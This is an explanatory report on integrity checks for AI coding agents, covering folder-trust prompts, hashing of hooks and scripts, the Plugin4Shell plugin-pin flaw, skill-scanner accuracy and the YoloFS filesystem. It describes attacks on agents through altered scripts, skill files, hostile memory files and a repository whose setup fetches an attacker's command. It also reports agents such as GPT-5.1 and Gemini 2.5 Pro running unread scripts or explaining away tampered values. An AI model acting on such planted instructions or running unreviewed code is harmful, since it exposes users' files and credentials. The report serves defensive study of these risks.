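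According to Anthropic's security guide, Claude Code saves trust for each directory and asks separately about a project's MCP servers. Anthropic recommends that users verify proposed changes to critical files. Users can run a command to clear earlier server approvals, but Anthropic's instructions on project approvals don't mention a new prompt when an approved server's definition changes.

In Claude Code, a newly downloaded project can't approve its own servers until the user trusts the folder. After that, approvals stored in the project's own settings count. In automated runs, where nobody is present to answer a prompt, Claude Code loads the project's servers without asking.

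Release notes from Anthropic (2026) for 30 October to 10 November list several small, related changes to Claude Code. One of its review commands now checks that the user trusts the folder before running Git. When a user adds a second folder to a session, Claude Code waits for that folder's own trust dialog before registering plugin sources from it. Both changes affect when Claude Code needs trust but don't address how long that trust should last. Claude Code also now refuses a stored copy of an organisation's centrally managed settings if the copy fails verification. Anthropic is therefore willing to check the integrity of settings, at least when administrators control them.

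Google's position appears unchanged. Google's *Trusted Folders* says Gemini CLI asks only once per folder. Users can also trust a parent folder, which covers everything inside it, presumably including projects they add later. According to the guide, the feature is off by default, so users who keep the default settings never see the trust dialog. Mindgard describes the dialog as part of normal first use, so either its researchers turned the feature on or the guide is out of date.

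Google has tightened Gemini CLI's trust rules for automated runs. An advisory, reproduced by the security company Miggo, announced that these runs would no longer trust a folder automatically, so an operator has to grant trust explicitly before the tool loads the project's settings. As with Anthropic's recent changes, the tool asks for trust in more situations but doesn't ask again when files change.

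### A software rule and a model's choice

Something harmful ran under a name that already seemed trustworthy both with these approvals and with the altered script in ClawSafety, but the failures happened at different points. In Cursor, the software stored a person's approval and applied it to a command the person had never seen, without involving the model. In ClawSafety, Sonnet 4.6 asked to run the altered script and could have opened the file first, as it did with the new script.

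The findings from Check Point and Mindgard are therefore not evidence that models trust familiar files. Cursor skipped the second prompt because its code compared names, and it would have done so with any model. Cursor's fix would probably not have stopped the altered script in ClawSafety, because that script was an ordinary workspace file and not part of the MCP settings.

The two kinds of failure also need different tests. A software rule gives the same result each time under the same conditions, so Check Point could learn a lot about Cursor's fix by adding one space and seeing whether a prompt appeared. A model may read a script in one run and skip it in the next, so even with many runs, researchers could only estimate how often it reads the script.

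Only the companies that make the tools can change what a stored approval covers. Until they do, users can clear old approvals or check the settings after each update, but most people won't keep this up. To keep an agent from running an altered script unread, the model's developer can train the model to inspect code more consistently, and the scaffold's maker can require the agent to read a script before running it. Users can also ask the agent to read scripts first, though the model may not always comply.

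Some cases involve both a software rule and a model's choice. When Claude Code asks about a command in its manual mode, the user can approve it once or allow it from then on. Suppose the sales office manager chooses the second option for the command that runs weekly_report, and Tom edits the script the next day. The command's text hasn't changed, so the stored permission still applies and the agent can run Tom's version without asking again. The model might notice a problem if it read the script first. A permission tied to the script's hash would lapse after any edit, even if the model never opened the file.

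## Hash checks in Codex hooks and plugin marketplaces

If a permission depends on a script's hash, software checks the script for changes every time, even if the model doesn't. People still have to decide which files to hash, when to record the hashes and who may replace them. Codex's hook check, introduced in 2026, covers only part of what a hook runs. Codex and three other coding agents did not compare hashes at all when they installed plugins.

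### The procedure step by step

An integrity check takes five steps:

1. Choose the files to protect, including everything that the command loads.
2. Review them, and record a hash of each reviewed version as the baseline.
3. Just before each use, compute the hashes again from the files' current contents.
4. Compare the results with the baseline, and stop if any hash differs or is missing.
5. Record a new baseline only after an authorised person has reviewed the change.

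Write H(f) for the hash of file f's current contents and b(f) for its baseline. The command may run only if

H(f) = b(f) for every file f that the command loads.

The hash comparison itself is dependable. Failures usually have other causes, such as a list that leaves out a file or a baseline that someone recorded from the wrong version.

A hash shows that a file changed but not what changed, so the reviewer also needs a saved copy of the old version. Files can also change in the short time between computing the hashes and running the command. Software can prevent this by copying the files to a place where nobody else can edit them, then hashing and running the copies.

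### A worked example with three files

In the invented sales office, suppose the weekly_report script loads a module (a separate file of code) called totals, which subtracts returns from sales. The script also reads a data file called regions, which lists the regions to include. Maria reviews all three files on Monday and finds them correct.

Suppose she records a hash for the script alone. On Wednesday Tom tidies the module and by mistake makes it subtract returns twice. In a week with $10,000 of sales and $500 of returns, the total should be $9,500, but Friday's report gives $9,000. The check passes because the script hasn't changed.

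Maria repairs the module and this time records hashes for all three files. The following week, Tom correctly adds a northern region to the data file. The check finds a mismatch and stops the report. Maria compares the file with her saved copy, sees one new line, accepts it and records a new hash. The check worked as intended, but the manager gets the report late.

Suppose instead that Maria reviews the files on Monday but doesn't record the hashes until Thursday, after Tom's mistaken edit to the module. The baseline now contains the hash of the faulty version, so the check passes on Friday and every Friday after that. If Maria later notices the error and restores the correct module, the check will report a mismatch and block it. The software could prevent this by computing each hash from the copy Maria is reading, at the moment she approves it.

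The sales figures are in a fourth file, which changes every week. Checking its hash would stop the report every Friday, and people would soon accept the new baseline without looking. It makes more sense to leave this file off the list and check it another way, such as confirming that it contains only dates and amounts. That is safe only if the script never runs anything in the file as code or uses it to find code to run.

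### Codex hashes the hook's definition

Hooks run without the model calling them, so a check on them can't rely on the model's judgement. According to Datadog Security Labs, OpenAI tightened Codex's rules in stages. Version 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from projects the user had not trusted. Version 0.129.0, described in *Codex CLI v0.129* (7 May 2026), began hashing each hook's definition. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup.

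A hook's definition specifies when the hook runs and what command it starts. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex stores a hash of the definition when the user approves it. If the hash later differs, or the hook is new, Codex skips the hook and shows a warning until the user reviews it. This also applies to hooks in a plugin, so installing the plugin doesn't approve them.

Skipping the hook is usually the right response, but it can remove a protection. For example, OpenAI suggests using a hook to scan prompts for secret keys. If a colleague edits that hook's definition, Codex keeps working without the scan until someone approves the new version. When a hook provides protection, stopping the work that depends on it would be safer.

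An organisation can avoid this with managed hooks, which its administrators install and Codex trusts without asking the user. Codex also has an option to bypass the review in automated runs, intended for organisations that have already vetted their hooks elsewhere. In both cases, someone outside Codex has to review the hooks.

The larger limitation is that the hash doesn't cover the scripts, programs or other files that a definition refers to. Datadog Security Labs, whose company is developing a related security product, points this out, and OpenAI's documentation supports it by describing a hash of the definition only. In the documentation's main example, each of the six hooks runs a separate Python file. If Tom edited one of those files, the definition would stay the same and Codex would run the new code without another review.

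Codex could also hash the script that the command names, but that hash wouldn't cover a module the script loads, and weekly_report loads one. The command's text also doesn't always show which script will run. In some of OpenAI's examples, the command gets the project's location from Git each time it runs and uses it to build the script's path.

Even the program that carries out the command can change. Datadog Security Labs found that a project's settings could change where the computer running Claude Code looked for Git. A routine Git command that Claude Code ran at startup then launched a program from the project instead. The command's name had not changed, so a hash of the command would have matched. The researchers conclude that no list of risky settings can be complete, because any program may use its settings to decide what code to run.

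A complete check must therefore cover the script, its modules, the program that runs it and any settings that affect which files it loads. A tracing tool can record every file that a command opens, but each trace covers only one run. If weekly_report loads an extra module at the end of each quarter, a trace from any other week will miss it. Hashing the whole project folder avoids that problem but causes more mismatches from harmless edits, and it still misses programs stored elsewhere on the computer.

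Codex's built-in check doesn't apply to ordinary scripts that the model runs, such as the altered one in ClawSafety. But Codex lets a hook examine a shell command before it runs, so an owner could write a hook that hashes the listed files and denies the command if any differ.

OpenAI calls such hooks a guardrail and warns that they are not a complete barrier, since Codex can often do the same work through another tool. According to the May 2026 documentation, hooks also missed some shell commands. If a hook found a mismatch and returned an instruction to ask the user, Codex would mark the hook as failed and run the command anyway, because it didn't yet support that response. To stop the command, the hook had to deny it outright.

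The checking script would need protection too, because Codex's hash covers only the definition that starts it. An organisation could keep the script in a folder that administrators control and the agent can't edit.

### Plugin4Shell: a pin without a comparison

A plugin marketplace is a catalogue that lists add-ons for an agent and where each one is stored, often a Git repository. The catalogue's owner can pin a plugin to the commit hash of a reviewed version. The plugin's author can keep publishing new code, but the agent should install it only after the catalogue's owner changes the pin.

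AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* (Nevo, Granat and Hoffman, 17 September 2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI asked Git for the pinned version of a plugin but didn't confirm that they had received it. Because of an ambiguity in how Git looks up names, someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code. The agent would still record a normal installation of the pinned version.

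The pinned hash in the catalogue was correct, but the agents never compared it with what they had installed, so nobody had to forge a hash or tamper with the catalogue. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix that checks which commit is in place after the download and aborts if it differs from the pin.

The attacker needed control of the repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) says the likely routes are a dishonest author, a stolen maintainer account or a repository that has changed owners. AIR Security's earlier research suggests that the last route is realistic. It reports that 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, were hijacked through the repositories behind them.

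Those figures come from AIR Security, as does the estimate that the flaw left "millions of agents" vulnerable. The estimate is of agents that had the flaw, not agents that were attacked. The company has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, because it sells two related products, Air Marketplace and Air Filter, and says customers who used them were unaffected. However, OpenAI's public changelog for Codex supports the basic finding, as it lists a new check on the commits of installed plugins.

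AIR Security calls the attack "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to do anything. Sakis (2026) specifies in *Plugin4Shell* that this applies when automatic updates are on. The victim must also have already installed the plugin.

The status of repairs, as far as Digital Matters could establish by 27 September, was as follows.

| Product | Repair | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released 16 June | Anthropic confirmed it to AIR Security, but the release notes don't mention it |
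| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | OpenAI lists the change, and AIR Security verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None found | No entry in the list of changes describes such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR Security on 4 August that it would not repair the product, which it is retiring |

Codex users who update regularly will have the repair, since Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 0.170.0 by 18 November. Claude Code users had less information, because the nine notes for the repaired version cover matters such as scrolling and dropped connections, which gave readers no reason to update quickly. Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four companies and no entry in the CVE system, the public register of software flaws.

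According to GitHub's documentation, which Digital Matters cites, later changes to a plugin's repository don't affect a pinned plugin, but AIR Security found that Copilot lacked this protection. Until this is fixed, users can limit who may add plugin sources and check which repositories their pins refer to.

Marketplaces can't fully solve the problem, because the agent itself has to make the comparison. AIR Security says a marketplace could block most of these attacks by accepting plugins only from certain hosts, which in practice means GitHub. That would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support, and it wouldn't help with Gemini CLI, where the flaw was different.

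Codex's hook check should have provided some protection before the repair, because a swapped plugin with a new hook would have triggered a review of the hook's definition. But if the swap had changed only the script behind a hook the user had already approved, the definition's hash would still have matched.

The repaired agents check plugins when they install them, but that check can't detect later edits to a plugin's files on the user's computer. If the catalogue's owner moves the pin to every new version without reviewing it, the check will pass each time and the plugin's author will again decide what users run.

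### What a matching hash proves

A pin is useful because someone reviewed the code before recording the hash, but many hashes are recorded without review. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer and automatically logs every action, along with a hash of each file its agent reads or writes.

The software compares the working folder before and after a script runs to find out what the script changed. When the agent hands work to a helper agent, the software hashes the helper's files only when it collects them, which may be some time after they were written. Brueckner and colleagues therefore say that a later match proves only that a file has not changed since its hash was recorded.

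A mismatch is stronger evidence because it proves that the contents differ from the recorded version, though the change may be legitimate. In the paper's main example, a scientist fixes a bug and produces a corrected figure, but a notebook entry still describes the old one. The hashes let the software mark the entry's citation as out of date.

K-Dense BYOK classes files as current, stale or unverified. The unverified category is a good idea for integrity checks in general, because without it a program would have to pass or fail files it never hashed. K-Dense BYOK doesn't hash files larger than 512 megabytes, and it scans at most 20,000 files in each comparison. It marks the affected steps when it reaches these limits. It also doesn't accept an unchanged size and date as proof that a file is the same.

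The agent has no tool for writing to the log. If it could rewrite its own baselines, it could make any version pass. But the agent can run commands, and the log is an ordinary text file in the project folder, so a script might be able to edit it directly unless the software confines those commands.

The paper's title calls the assistant's notebook "hash-chained". In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before, so a change to an old entry breaks the links that follow. An attacker who can rewrite the whole chain can repair those links, so someone needs to keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. Brueckner and colleagues designed the records for scientists who want to trace their results. The paper's comparison with two other platforms didn't test the log, let alone against an attacker.

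### When a baseline would have caught the ClawSafety script

Whether a hash check would catch the altered script in ClawSafety depends on when the hash was recorded. The altered script was probably in place before the first message, although Wei and colleagues may have replaced the original partway through. The new script was there from the start in at least one version of the test.

| Baseline recorded | Script altered before the conversation | Script altered partway through | New script there from the start |
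|---|---|---|---|
| From the original workspace | Mismatch | Mismatch | No baseline |
| At the start of the conversation | Match | Mismatch | Match |
| Just before the script runs | Match | Match | Match |

If the altered script was in place from the start, only a baseline from the original workspace would have exposed it. A scaffold that hashed every file at the start of each session would have recorded the harmful version as the baseline for later checks. Mindgard's proposal to hash files when the user approves a folder would have the same weakness if the attacker altered the script before approval.

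The researchers could easily test an early baseline by hashing the files after unpacking the workspace and before adding anything to it. With 50 to 60 files, this would take well under a second. In a real office, the owner wouldn't know when an attack was coming, so they would need to record hashes routinely after each review and keep them where an attacker who can edit the workspace can't replace them.

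An early baseline would not have listed the new script. A check that covered only listed files would have skipped it, while one that applied the rule to stop when a hash is missing would have blocked it. Sonnet refused the new script without a hash check, so an early baseline would have been most useful for the altered one.

Someone would then have had to respond to a mismatch. The adversarial material in this test included instructions for Sonnet to run the script. Similar material could include instructions for an agent to accept a new baseline, so the agent shouldn't have permission to do that. In the sales office, the decision should go to Maria, who can read the code. The manager can't read the code and is waiting for Friday's figures, and if the prompt goes there instead, the manager may well approve the change just to get the report.

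## Reading a script again before running it

A hash check can stop a changed script from running, but a person or the agent still has to read the changed version to find out whether it is safe. In ClawSafety, Sonnet 4.6 read the new script and refused it, but ran the altered familiar one without reading it again, if it had ever read it.

### What the reading has to cover

Before running weekly_report, the invented sales office's script, an agent needs to read the script's current contents, the code it loads and the data it acts on. The agent also needs some assurance that the computer will run the version the agent just read.

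Reading the present contents means opening the file now and reading all of it, instead of relying on the team's notes or the agent's memory of an earlier session. The harmful line in the Codecov script was line 525, so an agent that stopped after 200 lines would have missed it.

The code that a script loads matters as much as the script itself, as the faulty totals module showed. An agent can't read all of that code, because even a short script may rely on a public library with hundreds of files. It can reasonably stop at code that someone has already reviewed and pinned. The agent would read the office's own modules and only check that the library is the pinned version.

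Some of that code may be in compiled programs, which a model can't read as ordinary text. Quesma's *Introducing BinaryAudit* describes a test in which agents looked for backdoors in such programs without the source code. The best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 49% of tasks. Newer models may do better, but for now an agent has good reason to stop and ask when it finds a compiled file that nobody has vouched for.

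Data matters because the same code can be safe with one input and harmful with another. Suppose weekly_report saves its summary to a folder named in a settings file. If Tom changes that setting to the folder of closed accounts, the script could overwrite last year's final figures even though its code hasn't changed.

The model can't meet the last requirement alone, because its command gives only the script's location. The scaffold has to run the copy that the model read, or compare hashes just before the run. Otherwise, Tom could save an edit between the model's reading and the run.

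*The End of Code Review* (2026) points out that reading hostile code is also risky, because the code may contain text that manipulates the agent reviewing it.

### Three models and a changed settings file

In one ClawSafety case, three models ran a harmful script and differed in what they noticed afterwards. A skill file directed the agent to run a verification script, which loaded code that replaced values in a trusted settings file without reporting the change.

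GPT-5.1 did not detect the change and copied the attacker's values into all the documents it wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected that the values had changed but attributed this to a data-entry error and used them anyway. Sonnet 4.6 checked the workspace after the run, found the change, traced it to the code the script had loaded, and refused to use the altered values.

Wei and colleagues think the important difference is between noticing that something has changed and understanding why. That fits Sonnet's response, but Gemini didn't need the right explanation to avoid the harm. Even if someone had mistyped the values, they were still wrong, and Gemini should have asked the user before putting them in a document.

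Sonnet's success was also only partial, because the script had already overwritten the file by the time Sonnet checked. Checking afterwards kept the false values out of Sonnet's documents, and someone with a copy of the old settings could restore the file. But the same check would have come too late if the script had sent the company's passwords to a stranger.

Reading a script before running it can prevent harm, and checking the workspace afterwards can reveal effects that the reader did not foresee. Suppose reading catches 80% of harmful scripts and the later check catches half of the rest. Only 10% then go unnoticed, but 20% still run, so the later check is useful but cannot replace reading the script first.

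The paper does not specify whether Sonnet read this script before running it. Sonnet may have read the main file and missed the code that the file loaded, or it may have read nothing. In the paired test with a new script, by contrast, it traced the imports first and refused. So even the most careful of the three models did not reliably catch harmful code before running it.

It is also unclear how the researchers scored Sonnet's run. They give an overwritten settings file as an example of a successful attack, so the attack on Sonnet should count as one. But they attribute Sonnet's lower attack success rate on file changes to the checks it makes after running scripts, which makes sense only if they counted at least some runs with those checks as failed attacks.

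Wei and colleagues describe one outcome for each model. If they ran this case through the benchmark's usual three trials, that is the majority outcome, and one trial may have gone differently. They report the same three outcomes in the appendix when discussing attacks through web pages, although the case study places the attack in a skill file. They may have run two tests with matching results or described one test twice.

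### How often a reading catches harmful code

No published work appears to measure how well an agent judges a workspace script it is about to run. The nearest evidence comes from tools that screen skills before installation. Skills often contain scripts, and many of these tools use a language model to read the scripts.

Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested six such tools in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. The best overall, skill-vetter, is a set of instructions for a coding agent. The researchers had Claude Code follow these instructions and read every file without running any, which is close to what re-inspection would involve. With Qwen3.6 as the model, skill-vetter missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones.

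Among the tools that public skill catalogues use, Cisco's skill-scanner performed best. With the same model, it missed fewer malicious skills (4.9%) but flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. Two other tests found higher false alarm rates. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), the scanner flagged 1,465 of 4,000 harmless skills (37%) when using a language model. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), it flagged 40 of 60 (67%) with a small model running locally. The tests used different skills, models and rules for counting an alarm, so a scanner's published error rate may be a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

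*SkillVetBench* (2026) reports that its own model-based judge caught all 78 malicious skills and flagged none of the 22 harmless ones. With so few skills tested, the judge's true miss rate could still be about 5% and its false alarm rate about 15%.

*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) first searches each file for known warning signs, then has a language model read only the passages around any matches. This makes the check faster and reduces false alarms, but it also misses more problems.

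| Checker | Skills tested | Malicious caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 886 malicious, 591 harmless | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| Cisco's scanner with Qwen3.6 | The same skills | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| Cisco's scanner in *MalSkillBench* | 3,944 malicious, 4,000 harmless | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Cisco's scanner with a small local model | 80 malicious, 60 harmless | 85% | 67% |
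| SkillGate | 150 malicious, 1,500 harmless | 76.9% | 1.1% |
| SkillVetBench's judge | 78 malicious, 22 harmless | 100% | 0% |

Because most scripts are harmless, even a false-alarm rate of 6.3% can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If one in 1,000 scripts is harmful, then 10,000 scripts include 10 harmful ones. A checker as good as skill-vetter would catch about nine of them and flag about 630 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in 70 would be real. People who have dismissed that many false alarms may well dismiss a real one too.

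Something like this may already be happening at ClawHub, OpenClaw's public catalogue of skills. NVIDIA's scanner, one of those ClawHub uses, advised against installing 45.8% of the skills whose NVIDIA scan reports the researchers could collect. An earlier study they cite confirmed only 157 of 98,380 public skills as malicious. Even if that study missed many, warnings on nearly half the skills give users little help in choosing between them.

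The detectors often raised false alarms because they flagged a sensitive operation, such as reading a password, without considering whether the skill needed it for its stated purpose. For example, a script that uploads files to a company's own server needs that server's password. In some of the misses, a detector identified the harmful behaviour but then rated it as minor or dismissed it in a later review. Gemini made a similar mistake in ClawSafety when it noticed the changed settings and explained them away.

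Better instructions can help with both kinds of mistake. The researchers revised skill-vetter's instructions based on these failures and improved its average score in eight of nine settings, by up to 22.7 points. The score combines misses and false alarms.

Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, found the same tendency towards false alarms in ordinary code. They tested 13 models, most small and openly available, with different prompts and settings. In 51% of these combinations, more than half of the files that a model flagged were harmless. The models rarely missed malicious files, although the sample had only ten. GPT-4.1, the only proprietary model, was almost perfect, which suggests that the others' poor results don't apply to all models. The files were also short, and in a separate task, naming the specific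 signs of harm in malicious packages, the models did worse on longer packages.

*PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) reports that AI code reviewers caught between 42% and 79% of malicious changes when each complete change was presented as a single proposal. Claude Code using Sonnet 4.6 caught the most. The paper gives no false-alarm rate.

In all these tests, someone had asked the model to look for harm or review code. An agent preparing a sales report may read a script mainly to find out how to run it. In the earlier tests with a planted Python component, the harmful code usually ran even when the agent had inspected the file first. A separate review, with an explicit question about what the script could damage, should therefore work better than relying on the agent to notice a problem while doing another task.

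An agent with a saved copy of the old version can also compare how the two versions behave. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a tool that runs a program's new version on many automatically generated inputs. It raises an alarm when the new version does something unusual that the old version does not do with the same input. On average, Lily detected 90% of 13 commits with backdoors and raised false alarms on 0.2% of 432 safe ones. For complete releases, which contain many more changes, the figures were 83% and 4.3%.

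Lily's low false-alarm rate for single commits is impressive, but the comparison with the skill scanners is loose because the programs and kinds of harm were different. Lily also takes ten minutes per check and needs a program that developers have already set up for this sort of testing, and few office scripts are. It also has to run the suspect code, so it needs an environment where that code can't do damage.

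### A harmful command that was not in the files

Even a perfect reader can't find a malicious command that isn't in the files. In June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, demonstrated this with a software project whose files contained no such command.

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a developer who asks Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent follows the project's setup instructions, and during setup a command arrives from outside the project. The command gives an attacker control of the computer with the developer's privileges, including access to stored passwords and keys. The developer sees only routine setup messages.

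A hash check would not have helped, because the project's files never changed. The attacker could also have replaced the outside command at any time, so a setup that was harmless when tested on Monday could have given the attacker control of the computer on Tuesday.

Hall and Engelbrecht slightly overstate their case when they conclude that no scanner or human reviewer could have caught the attack. A reviewer could not have seen the harmful command, but the project's own code had to request and run it. A careful reader could have noticed that the setup would run whatever arrived, and refused for that reason alone. However, many legitimate installers also download and run things, so refusing all such scripts would block a lot of ordinary work.

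The researchers recommend that agents show users what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script it starts and anything that script fetches. This would extend re-inspection to material that isn't yet in the workspace when the agent first looks. The software would have to hold the fetched material until someone had reviewed it, then run that same copy, because fetching it again would open another gap between checking and use.

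The post describes a single demonstration and gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how often Claude Code would behave this way. 0DIN also sells a security scanner for AI systems. Neither point matters much to the main lesson, because one working example is enough to support it.

### Three rules for when to read

Reading every script before every run would be the simplest rule, but it takes time. Suppose an agent runs a project's 12 scripts a total of 200 times over some months. Three of the scripts change once each after their first use, and the agent then runs them again.

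If the agent reads a script before every run, it reads scripts 200 times. If it reads each script at first use and again after a change, it does so 15 times, 12 for first uses and 3 for changes. If it reads only scripts with new names, it does so 12 times and misses all three changes.

The last column of the table applies skill-vetter's false-alarm rate of 6.3% to these readings, assuming that every version is harmless. The rate for ordinary workspace scripts could be quite different.

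| Rule | Readings | Changed versions read | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every run | 200 | 3 of 3 | 12.6 |
| At first use and after each change | 15 | 3 of 3 | 0.9 |
| Only when the name is new | 12 | 0 of 3 | 0.8 |

Reading a script after each change requires three more readings than reading only scripts with new names, and it covers every version that runs. Compared with reading before every run, it requires 185 fewer readings and avoids about 12 interruptions.

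The time saved depends on the checker. SkillGate took about 2.2 seconds for a file that needed the language model and 0.14 seconds for one that didn't. At 2.2 seconds each, 200 readings take a little over seven minutes and 15 take 33 seconds. Another scanner in the same study, which also used a language model, took about 6.3 seconds per file. At that rate, 200 readings take 21 minutes and 15 take about a minute and a half. This is little time over several months, so for a small project false alarms may be the stronger argument against constant reading.

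SkillGate also sent the model 77% less text than full reading would, by skipping files with no warning signs and showing the model only parts of the others. It therefore doesn't provide the complete reading that a careful check requires, and it missed 23% of malicious skills. An agent that needs only 15 readings can probably read each script in full.

With S scripts, C later changes and R runs, the first rule requires R readings and the second requires at most S + C. The second rule therefore saves many readings when scripts run often and change rarely. A script that someone edits before each run needs a reading every time under either rule.

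The second rule requires the agent's software to detect changes, for example by hash, in everything a script loads as well as in the script itself. If one of the three changes were to a module that all 12 scripts use, the agent might need to reread all 12, for a total of 12 + 2 + 12 = 26 readings, still far fewer than 200.

The software also needs a lasting record of which versions the agent has read. Without one, every script would count as unread in each new session. If the 200 runs took place in 200 separate sessions, the agent would have to read the script 200 times under the second rule. The record should also include the agent's verdict, because a script that the agent read and refused on Monday shouldn't pass on Tuesday just because it hasn't changed.

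Reading a script before every run gives the agent more chances to notice something it missed. The benefit is limited because the harmful version has already run once by the second reading, and the same model may well make the same mistake again. Rereading could still be worthwhile for a script that sends payments, where stopping the second run might save a lot of money.

Sonnet's behaviour in the paired ClawSafety test resembles the third rule, or something weaker. An agent that reads every script whose name is new to it would have read the altered script at least once. If the meeting notes and to-do list made the name seem established before Sonnet had opened the file, Sonnet could have skipped even that first reading. The second rule would have required Sonnet to read the script, though it might still have missed the harm.

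None of the three rules would have revealed the outside command in 0DIN's demonstration. Under the second rule, a script that fetches and runs outside material should count as changed whenever it fetches something new.

### Files that the agent itself has changed

These rules also apply to an agent's own edits, which it may be tempted to exempt because it wrote them. Docker's *Workspace trust* advises people who run agents in Docker sandboxes to treat files an agent has modified like a proposed change from an untrusted contributor, and to review them before trusting them on their own computer.

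The advice is necessary because, by default, a sandboxed agent works directly in the user's folder, so its changes appear there immediately. The sandbox may limit what a script can do inside it, but those limits no longer apply if the user later runs the script outside.

Some files can trigger commands that the user didn't choose to run. Docker's examples include build files, code editor settings and the hooks that Git runs when someone makes a commit. An ordinary Git diff doesn't show changes to these hooks, so Docker tells users to check them separately. Someone who reviewed only the diff could approve the session's work and then trigger an unread command by committing it.

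Docker's advice also helps when a file's apparent provenance is misleading. An agent that edits weekly_report may be following instructions from a hostile email or memory file, as Claude Haiku 4.5 was in *Bad Memory*. After the edit, the file still has its old name, and its most recent change came from the owner's own assistant.

The agent that made an edit is a poor choice to review it, because whatever misled it may still be in its context. Starting a fresh session removes the old conversation, but the new session may still load a hostile memory file. *The End of Code Review* adds that a model may overlook the kinds of flaws it tends to write. A different model would be a better reviewer, as would Maria for a script that handles payments.

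## Limiting and recording what a script changes

Even a careful reader will miss some harmful scripts, so it helps to limit what a misjudged script can do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes that software outside the model check where content came from before the agent takes a consequential action.

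### How YoloFS holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues put their controls in the filesystem, which handles every request to read or change a file, after studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Many existing controls examine the text of a command, so a rule against the usual delete command misses a deletion by a Python script. In these reports, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases where its reaction was known, and there was some permanent loss in 40% of cases where the outcome was known.

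YoloFS sits between the agent and the real files. If weekly_report, the script from the invented sales office, overwrites a file, YoloFS saves the new version separately and leaves the original unchanged. The agent's later commands read the new version, so work continues normally. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed, moved or deleted.

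The agent can then return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in its history, so the user can still see what went wrong. The agent can't accept its own changes, so at the end the user reviews the overall result and accepts it, discards it or leaves it for later.

Undoing a change doesn't help if a script has already read a secret, so YoloFS controls access to sensitive files in advance. Each file or folder has a rule, such as allow, read-only, deny or ask. If a script tries to open a password file with an "ask" rule, YoloFS pauses the script and shows the user the file, the operation and the program. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access. The user can make an answer permanent, but the agent can't change the rules.

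Some coding tools already had an undo feature, but it covered less. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhong and colleagues report that Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot tracked edits from their own editing tools but missed changes made by shell commands, including any made by a script.

### Results on routine and destructive tasks

The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6, the model used in ClawSafety's script comparison. They first gave the agent 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. A test program answered for the user, allowing every request and choosing "don't ask again" where it could.

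In 11 further tasks, an ordinary command also did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and the agents got no hint to look for trouble. The harmful code was sometimes in a readable script, and sometimes behind a chain of other files or in a compiled program.

| Agent | Routine tasks completed | User interactions per routine task | Outcome of the 11 destructive tasks |
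|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | Agent undid 8, user could reject 3 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 10 did damage, agent asked in 1 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | Agent asked in all 11 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 10 did damage, agent asked in 1 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 9 did damage, 2 commands failed to run |

YoloFS roughly halved Claude Code's interactions, mostly because it never interrupted work inside the project folder. For files outside the folder, the average was 0.9 interactions per task with YoloFS and 1.1 without it. These counts leave out the final review, so YoloFS moves some of the user's work to the end of the session.

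Codex needed equally few interactions on routine tasks. In the destructive tasks, it asked to run each command outside its sandbox. The prompt showed the command but not the damage it would do, so Zhong and colleagues counted these cases as neither successes nor failures.

Three of the tasks used compiled programs whose source code Sonnet didn't have, and it undid the damage in two of them. Reviewing changes afterward has an advantage over reading a script beforehand, because the agent can judge a list of deleted files without understanding the code that deleted them.

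In one of the three cases that Sonnet accepted, a deployment script deleted the project's source folder, and Sonnet noticed but considered this normal. In the other two, a command reset the project's settings, and Sonnet judged the new values to be expected. These were the only two tasks centred on settings, so they were the closest to the ClawSafety attack that altered a trusted settings file. Sonnet caught the change in that attack but missed both of these, so its judgement of such changes seems unreliable.

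Eleven tasks are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Eight successes are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 94%. No real users took part, so the tests don't measure how often someone would catch the other three cases at the final review.

### What YoloFS cannot undo

YoloFS controls access to files and leaves network traffic, databases and online services to other software. It can restore a deleted file, but it can't retrieve a password that a script has sent to a stranger. In the tests, work inside the project folder needed no permission. A script running there could read a secret stored in the project and send it out, and the list of changed files might be empty.

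None of the 11 destructive tasks involved leaked data. The results are good evidence that YoloFS helps with deleted and overwritten files, but they don't measure how well its access prompts prevent leaks.

### A gate that checks sources

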